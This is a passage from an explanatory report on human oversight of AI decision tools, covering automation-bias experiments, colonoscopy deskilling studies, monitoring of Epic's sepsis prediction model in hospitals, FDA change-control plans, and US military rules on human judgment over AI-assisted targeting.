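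In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after an AI recommendation. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the lower rate among the most knowledgeable does not by itself show better judgment. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

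Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, addressed part of this problem by looking separately at wrong advice. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the public 18.2%. Cadets had also done better during practice (77% against 52%), but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice performance and background in AI.

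Military training may explain the gap, but so could motivation or the three years between the two surveys. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could correct themselves only if they received a recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates how often people wrongly overrode the AI. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it to reach 45% of all trials. The count appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. Without a cleaner measure of wrong overrides, the experiment doesn't show whether cadets would improve on the AI's decisions.

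### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Across 1,443 examinations, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

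A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results after the AI period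 were no better or worse than before it.

Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it the stronger of the two. It doesn't rule out a small loss, since experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI use than before. The Polish study estimated a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the results conflict less than the headline findings suggest.

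The studies also tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres were using it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to the prompts might look less carefully without them, then recover once the AI has been withdrawn. Until larger studies test this, a hospital that expects its staff to take over from a failed system has good reason to check how they perform without it. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on work in every shift would give staff practice and let the hospital measure their performance.

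### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue that oversight policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. An agency can point to the official who approves each decision to defend a system it couldn't justify on its merits. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control.

Sánchez recounts the case of a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using past spending on their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse checking one score at a time could hardly have noticed the flaw, which researchers found by comparing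 the records of 49,618 patients. If the law had required a nurse to approve every score, that approval would have made the system look fairer without correcting it.

One reply is that most experiments give people little chance to become good overseers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included experiments in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. In those experiments, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12). In the others they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. This argument supports human oversight only in jobs that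 provide feedback. An official who stops someone's benefits, for example, may never learn whether the decision was right.

Defenders can also point to the overseer in the worked example, who misses 40% of errors but still reduces the total from 50 to 39. And if a legislature dropped the oversight requirement, agencies might keep the flawed system and remove the official.

Green's proposal for review before use answers that objection, so the dispute is mostly about what a human's sign-off proves. The experiments support Green's view that a human's presence should not be accepted as evidence of safety. They do not justify removing overseers who have been shown to prevent more harm than they cause on the system they oversee.

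### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Teaching people about AI is the easiest remedy to arrange, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the trial with planted errors, the doctors who received the wrong advice reasoned less accurately even though they had all taken a course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people easier to sway.

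Practice on cases with known answers looks more promising. Berger and colleagues found that experiments offering both AI explanations and feedback had a positive average result (0.30), while those offering only explanations had a negative one (−0.31). The positive estimate is uncertain, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

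Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer has more direct support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and some still switched to the wrong answer. Judging first also takes as long as doing the task without AI. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. The method is best kept for a small number of serious decisions.

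In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not over-rely on it in the same way, but they were only about as accurate as people with no help.

A second reader helps most when the two readers judge separately. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combined human and AI judgments were more accurate than either alone because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Two overseers who have seen the same wrong suggestion may make the same mistake.

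The rule for settling disagreements is equally important. Suppose two independent overseers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. If either can override the system, they leave 8 of the original 50 errors but add about 38, for a total of 46, compared with 39 for one overseer. If both must agree to override it, they leave 32 errors and add fewer than one. A hospital that fears missed cancers far more than false alarms might still prefer to let either overseer override the system.

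AI may be able to serve as the second reader in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Reading workload also fell by 44%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Showing users the AI's uncertainty has not helped much so far. In an article from the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggests that systems display the probability of each output and that hospitals teach users how the system reasons. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displayed confidence nor explanations made a significant difference on average. Explanations may still help in some cases, since *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An outline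 around a suspected tumour is probably easy to check in this sense, but a page of plausible medical argument may not be.

Some people also use information about reliability better than others. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Matched members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% against 11.4%).

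The case for rotating overseers is that people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour. This is good evidence that long watches are a problem, but weaker evidence that rotation solves it, because each new overseer has to learn what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. If overseers of an AI system needed the same preparation for every half-hour watch, rotation would add 50% to 100% to staff time. Rotation is better suited to work where each case stands alone, such as checking separate images, than to following an agent through a long task.

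Planted errors can be used to measure whether the other remedies work. Airport security software can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then show the screener whether they spotted it. People overseeing AI could be tested the same way, which would give them feedback that the job might not otherwise provide. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error immediately might limit this loss of trust, and would stop a false diagnosis from reaching a patient.

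The test has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the overseer's performance. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The test also needs a few hundred cases known to be correct, mixed in without warning. In 500 such cases, an overseer who wrongly overrides 2% would spoil about 10, and one who wrongly overrides 4% would spoil about 20. In the worked example, that difference determines whether the overseer reduces the number of errors or adds to it.

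## Oversight of AI in hospitals

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, makes a widely used sepsis warning that is the best-documented example of what happens when nobody counts an AI tool's mistakes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss, so hospitals want software that checks every patient's record for them.

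### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have speeded up.

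Both AUROC figures could be correct, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also an input to the model. A model built this way can score well by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

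Results elsewhere varied widely. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would have been most useful at these hospitals.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

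| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) are consistent with the independent results. But one hospital can't simply use another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

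Even the 60% figure is generous, because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. The model can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without one. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The way analysts count alerts can also change how accurate a model appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied an untuned copy of the new version at three Boston-area hospitals. When they judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62,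 with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what nurses experience, because they receive alerts as they come and can't know which score will be the highest.

The two studies differ on muting, which silences further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, because a false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. That figure probably overstates the danger, since staff may still be watching the patient after the first alert. A hospital that mutes alerts can check this risk by counting how often sepsis begins while alerts are muted.

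According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some of those still using the old version may have tested it on their own patients and found it adequate. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so nobody has yet shown that the new version saves lives at the four systems.

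### From local test to withdrawal

A hospital can divide the work on a sepsis warning as follows. Job titles differ, but each task needs a named person.

| Step | Vendor | Data team | Clinical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | Explains how it built the model | Runs the model on past patients' records | A senior clinician settles what counts as sepsis |
| Silent trial | Fixes technical faults | Scores current patients without showing anyone the scores | A senior reviewer reads the records of missed cases and false alarms |
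| Live use | Supports the software | Checks that scores arrive | Doctors and nurses assess flagged patients |
| Monitoring | Passes on faults found elsewhere | Charts alerts, misses and delays | A safety officer investigates and can pause the tool |
| Update | Supplies the new version | Compares old and new on the same patients | A committee approves the switch |
| Withdrawal | Helps remove the tool | Turns off alerts and keeps the records | The safety officer makes sure a fallback is working |

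The silent trial is the hospital's best chance to measure the model's performance without its scores affecting care, because clinicians can't see them. Tuttle and colleagues collected their data this way. The hospital can also use the trial to choose an alert threshold by counting how many alerts a day each option would produce and asking whether the nurses could respond to them all.

A silent trial is harder once staff rely on a tool. The four health systems could not run both versions of the sepsis model silently, because they depended on its alerts for patient care. Instead, they let the new version raise alerts and kept the old one running in the background. This is a practical way to handle an update, but the comparison may slightly favour the new version, because its alerts could influence which patients doctors test and treat for sepsis.

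Withdrawing an AI tool is the step hospitals seem least prepared for. Singh called for models that hospitals can easily test and turn off if they prove useless. The rollback criteria a hospital sets before launch can include when to stop using the tool, such as when fewer than one in ten alerts are right.

Responsibility can also be divided among too many people. In a 2024 survey by the US government's health technology office, ASTP/ONC, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. The most common evaluators were a dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Several reviewers may catch more problems than one would, but only if each knows which checks they are responsible for.

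### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop a dangerous complication without extra treatment. Another 20 cases occur among the 900 patients it doesn't flag. The model's flags are correct 40% of the time, and it catches 40 of the 60 cases, or 67%.

Suppose the alerts lead doctors to treat 40 more patients, and the treatment prevents 20 of the complications. The records then show only 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so only 20% of the alerts appear correct. The model also appears to catch only 20 of 40 cases, or 50%. Its measured accuracy has fallen because the treatment prevented the other 20 complications.

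Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how a model's alerts can distort measures of its accuracy by changing treatment in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that appeared correct was off by about 65% of its true value, even though the model had not changed. A data team that trusted this figure might retrain or abandon a good model.

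They propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − *C* / *A*,

where *A* is the share of patients flagged and *C* is the change in the overall rate of complications that the model caused. In the example, *A* is 0.10 and *C* is −0.02, so the true share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. To find *C*, analysts estimate how much the treatment reduces the risk and how many more patients now receive it. Here the treated share rises by four percentage points and the treatment prevents a complication in half of the extra patients, which gives the 0.02.

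The correction worked well in simulations, but it depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, for reasons that aren't in the records, the estimate will be wrong, and no test can reveal the error. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't yet correct the results of a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

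To measure a model's accuracy without its alerts changing the outcomes, a hospital could withhold them from a random group of patients. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help. It is much harder to defend once they are part of normal care, because the patients without alerts may come to harm. Tracking deaths or complications is safer, but the results are difficult to interpret. If outcomes don't improve, the model may be poor, doctors may be ignoring it, or there may be no effective treatment.

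Bias can also make a sepsis alert look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction and a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help a patient qualify as a case. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not rise after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been prompting doctors there for years. The count also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

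### What monitors may see

A vendor can count the alerts its software raised, but checking whether they were right requires blood results, doctors' notes and records of how the illness progressed, all of which are confidential. The vendor, which knows the model, therefore often does not know the outcomes, and the hospital that has this information may not know how the model works.

Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by having each health system run the same analysis on its own patients and share only the results, not patient data. This requires the hospitals to agree on one definition of sepsis and apply it in the same way. It also means that nobody outside can reread a doubtful case. Ethics board restrictions also prevented Tuttle and colleagues from releasing their data.

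Small samples and privacy risks affect checks for bias most, because these checks require details such as race and age and divide patients into small groups. Oregon Health & Science University had 36,211 visits in the study but only 53 Black patients with sepsis. A small hospital might have two or three, which is too few to measure bias and few enough that publishing the number could identify someone. Combining counts from many hospitals helps with both problems.

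### How many hospitals check

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and based on survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% of the hospitals using models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger health systems. Nong warned that poorer and rural hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that developers may have designed for very different patients.

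ASTP/ONC reports that, in the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI checked accuracy, 74% checked bias and 79% monitored or evaluated models after launch. These figures include hospitals that did so for only a few models. The shares that did so for all or most models were lower, at 71%, 57% and 58%. Accuracy and bias checks on all or most models were still more common than in 2023, when the shares were 63% and 44%.

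The breakdown by type of hospital, which appears to use the stricter count, shows where monitoring is missing:

| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

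Hospitals reported on their own practice, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of those invited replied. A "yes" could mean a weekly review or a single check two years ago. When asked about monitoring, 18% answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey went to the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's technology.

### The FDA's change plans

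AI developers want to improve their products often, but the FDA, the US regulator, normally has to review a medical device again after a significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance. In its first application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. Once the FDA accepts this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

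The maker of software that reads brain scans might, for instance, get a plan accepted that allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still catches a stated share of bleeds. Using it to look for tumours would be a different purpose, so it would fall outside the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective, and that plans include performance requirements and rules on labelling or notification. The hospital's data team learns from the notification when to set a new baseline. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't apply to software that the FDA does not regulate as a device, such as a program that predicts missed appointments.

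The FDA's position on measuring performance in real use is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency said manufacturers should generally have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan". In April 2026, the head of the agency's device centre said it intended to finalise the guidance, MedTech Dive reported, though an FDA agenda placed the document on its lower-priority "B-list".

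In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this because tests before release reveal less about a system whose answers vary, but the monitoring it would depend on is often missing. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. Okunola adds in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. If the FDA accepts more risk at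 approval, it would make sense to require each manufacturer to have a funded monitoring plan that states what result would take the device off the market.

### Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for US veterans. It listed 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024, and its uses of generative AI rose from one to 27. These figures come from *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

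GAO found in 2023 that VA's inventory lacked some required information and contained errors, and it recommended a correction that VA had not made by September 2025. A safety officer can't arrange monitoring for a tool that is missing from the inventory or wrongly described in it. VA officials also reported trouble hiring AI specialists and paying for technical resources, and said that privacy policy can prevent them from sharing information about generative AI risks with other agencies. GAO's framework for federal AI calls for a plan to monitor each system and regular checks that it is still useful. The testimony did not assess how accurate VA's tools were or whether any had harmed patients.

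*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a nationwide VA risk score for veterans through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The score's performance drifted only slightly between 2016 and 2019. Over the full period, according to the summary in *From model failure to system harm*, false positives increased and a smaller share of the veterans it flagged had the predicted outcome. The drift study recommends regular audits to recertify such algorithms and real-time alerts to the staff who use them. A large national system has enough patients to detect this sort of decline, but most hospitals don't.

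### Can small hospitals do the work?

Suppose a rural hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis a year and its model catches 30 of them. The best estimate of the share it catches is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If the model began to catch only half, even a full year of results would not let the hospital distinguish the decline from chance. If twenty such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 1,000 cases, and the range would narrow to about 57% to 63%.

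Small hospitals are short of staff and software, but improving both wouldn't give them enough cases to measure how well an AI tool works. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), an e-book sponsored by Microsoft, says that many rural hospitals lack the patients, expertise and resources to maintain AI models. Some still manage part of this work. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes how North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital, set up a process for approving AI tools and monitoring their results.

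Shared monitoring is therefore the better way to check accuracy and bias. Health systems already offer a version of it, which may be one reason their member hospitals monitor more often than independent ones, although they also tend to have more money. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests the hospitals in the association's quality-improvement registries as another possible base. A shared service would still have to report each hospital's results separately. At the four systems that tested Epic's new version, a pooled average would have hidden that almost twice as many flagged patients had sepsis in Oregon as in Michigan.

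Vendors could do the same job at lower cost, since they already have the software in every customer's hospital and know when each version changed. But they have an interest in the result and can choose a case definition that favors their product. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were far better than the independent ones, while independent evaluation supported its figures for the second. A hospital cannot tell in advance whether a vendor's figures are reliable. Vendor-run monitoring would be easier to trust if an outside body defined a case and could check the counts against patients' records.

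Hospitals have to do some of the monitoring themselves, because only local staff can see that nurses have stopped answering alerts or that blood results reach the model late. The hospital in the example would have 20 missed cases a year, or about one every two and a half weeks, so a senior clinician could read the full record of each one. If a hospital can't spare anyone for that, it is probably safer not to turn the tool on.

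## Human judgment in military use

US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

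### What counts as appropriate

The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association have both pointed out. Its other provisions do give the phrase some content:

- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
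- The armed services must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- They must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment and to follow the law of war.

People can exercise this judgment well before the weapon fires. For example, a warship's captain might switch on an automatic defence against incoming missiles, which then picks and shoots at targets faster than anyone could approve each shot. Before switching it on, the captain judges whether the threat justifies automatic fire and whether any friendly aircraft are in the way.

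Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally want a person to understand the circumstances of a particular attack and be able to limit or stop it. The two standards differ most when a weapon searches for its own targets. A commander might send a drone to destroy any enemy tank it finds in a valley over the next six hours. The commander has used judgment in choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target, which could satisfy the directive. A supporter of meaningful human control could object that the commander doesn't know which tanks the drone will hit or who will be near them.

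Requiring a person to approve each strike adds little judgment if the approver has only ten seconds and a blurred image, so it is not necessarily stricter than either standard. The warship's captain may have made a well-informed decision without approving any individual shot.

The 2023 revision kept the wording of the 2012 rule, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The wording can cover both missile defence and a homing torpedo, but this flexibility makes violations hard to identify. Outsiders also can't infer the standard from past decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which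 has used armed drones abroad.

### Weapons that select targets and tools that propose them

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

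Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how precisely the operator chose the target. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks the operator picked is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific target group. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is too broad to be a specific target group. A weapon that can work in both ways needs the same senior review as an autonomous one.

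In that review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Software that proposes targets for people to approve may fall outside the directive. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The directive treats pointing out and ranking targets as semi-autonomous functions when they are part of a weapon system, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. It relies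 on a separate military dictionary to define "weapon system", so officials could argue either way about whether the directive covers command-post software that sends coordinates to a bomber crew.

| System | Human-judgment rule | Senior review | Monitoring under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Applies | Twice, unless exempt or waived | Required, and reviewers check the arrangements before the weapon enters service |
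| Semi-autonomous weapon | Applies | Not required | Required |
| Targeting tool that is not part of a weapon | Doesn't apply | Not required | Not required |

A targeting tool avoids senior review as long as people select the targets, however officials classify it. The review is lighter because a person can still stop a mistaken strike, but this justification holds only if that person has a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. If not, a tool that proposes hundreds of targets a day could cause more deaths than an autonomous weapon that three officials examined twice.

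### Where the revision stands

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so a newer text may have replaced some of the 2023 provisions.

The memorandum contains little about what the new version should require. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, said that people already expected an update and that the pace of technological change justified one. The update's value would depend on its content, which was not yet known. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026)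 favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to US troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases involving tools that recommend targets. An answer would have to address the gap in the present directive, because a tool that is not a weapon can still mistake an allied convoy for an enemy one.

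NSPM-11 partly closes that gap in principle. It calls for all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This applies to targeting tools as well as weapons. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, but it doesn't specify how often anyone should monitor a system or what result should lead them to switch it off.

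### From image to strike

Suppose software analysing drone video flags a warehouse as a missile store. A second program compares the location with other intelligence reports, adds coordinates and puts the warehouse near the top of a list of proposed targets. The table shows how military staffs typically divide the work that follows, though practice varies.

| Decision | Usual reviewer | Evidence the reviewer needs |
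|---|---|---|
| Is this really a missile store? | Intelligence analyst | The original video, its date and reports from other sources |
| Is it still one today? | Intelligence analyst | Recent images, and signs that people have moved the missiles |
| How many civilians might the strike harm? | Targeting specialist | Nearby homes, the time of day and the weapon's effects |
| Would the strike be lawful? | Military lawyer, advising the commander | The evidence for the target's identity and the estimate of civilian harm |
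| Should the strike go ahead? | Commander | All of the above, including doubts and disagreements |

Staff may have days to examine a fixed building but only minutes to decide about a missile launcher that is about to move. The directive sets no minimum time. When the evidence is weak, a commander can usually allow more time for the building, but the decision about the launcher may have to rest on whatever the reviewers can check before it leaves.

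Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can encourage automation bias. Coordinates accurate to the metre can still be for a warehouse that stopped holding missiles last month.

Having several reviewers protects against misidentifying a target only if they look at separate evidence. If they all read the same AI-written summary, they can all approve the same wrong target. The lawyer and the commander may add little protection, because both usually depend on the analyst's identification of the target.

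Reviewers can also supply checked answers that monitoring needs by reporting each proposal they reject and each strike found to have hit the wrong target. These answers are incomplete because, after a strike, the building may be rubble on enemy-held ground, and nobody may ever learn whether it held missiles. Rejected proposals are therefore likely to be better documented than mistaken approvals, which are the more serious errors.

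### A thousand targets in 24 hours

In the 2026 US campaign against Iran, called Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry report that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the pace of operations was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

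A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It would be a mistake to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of review, because many people can work at once. The average time is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works / targets.

If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. With 100 reviewers, the average would be 72 minutes. The published figures don't include the number of reviewers, so readers can't tell from them whether the targets were reviewed carefully or hardly at all.

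The figures also don't show how many of the 1,000 targets people rejected. That number can't be calculated from the strike total, because several strikes may hit one target. Analysts may have checked some of these sites months earlier, since armed forces often draw up target lists before a war. The figures don't show how often the system was wrong, either. At an error rate of 1%, it would have proposed ten wrong targets in the first day, and at 5%, 50.

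If a proper review took one hour of human work per target in total, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would need 84 people on 12-hour shifts. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that puts its later capacity at 5,000 targets in a day, which would need 417 people. A command that increases proposals fivefold but can't find another 333 reviewers has to shorten the reviews or leave some proposals unused.

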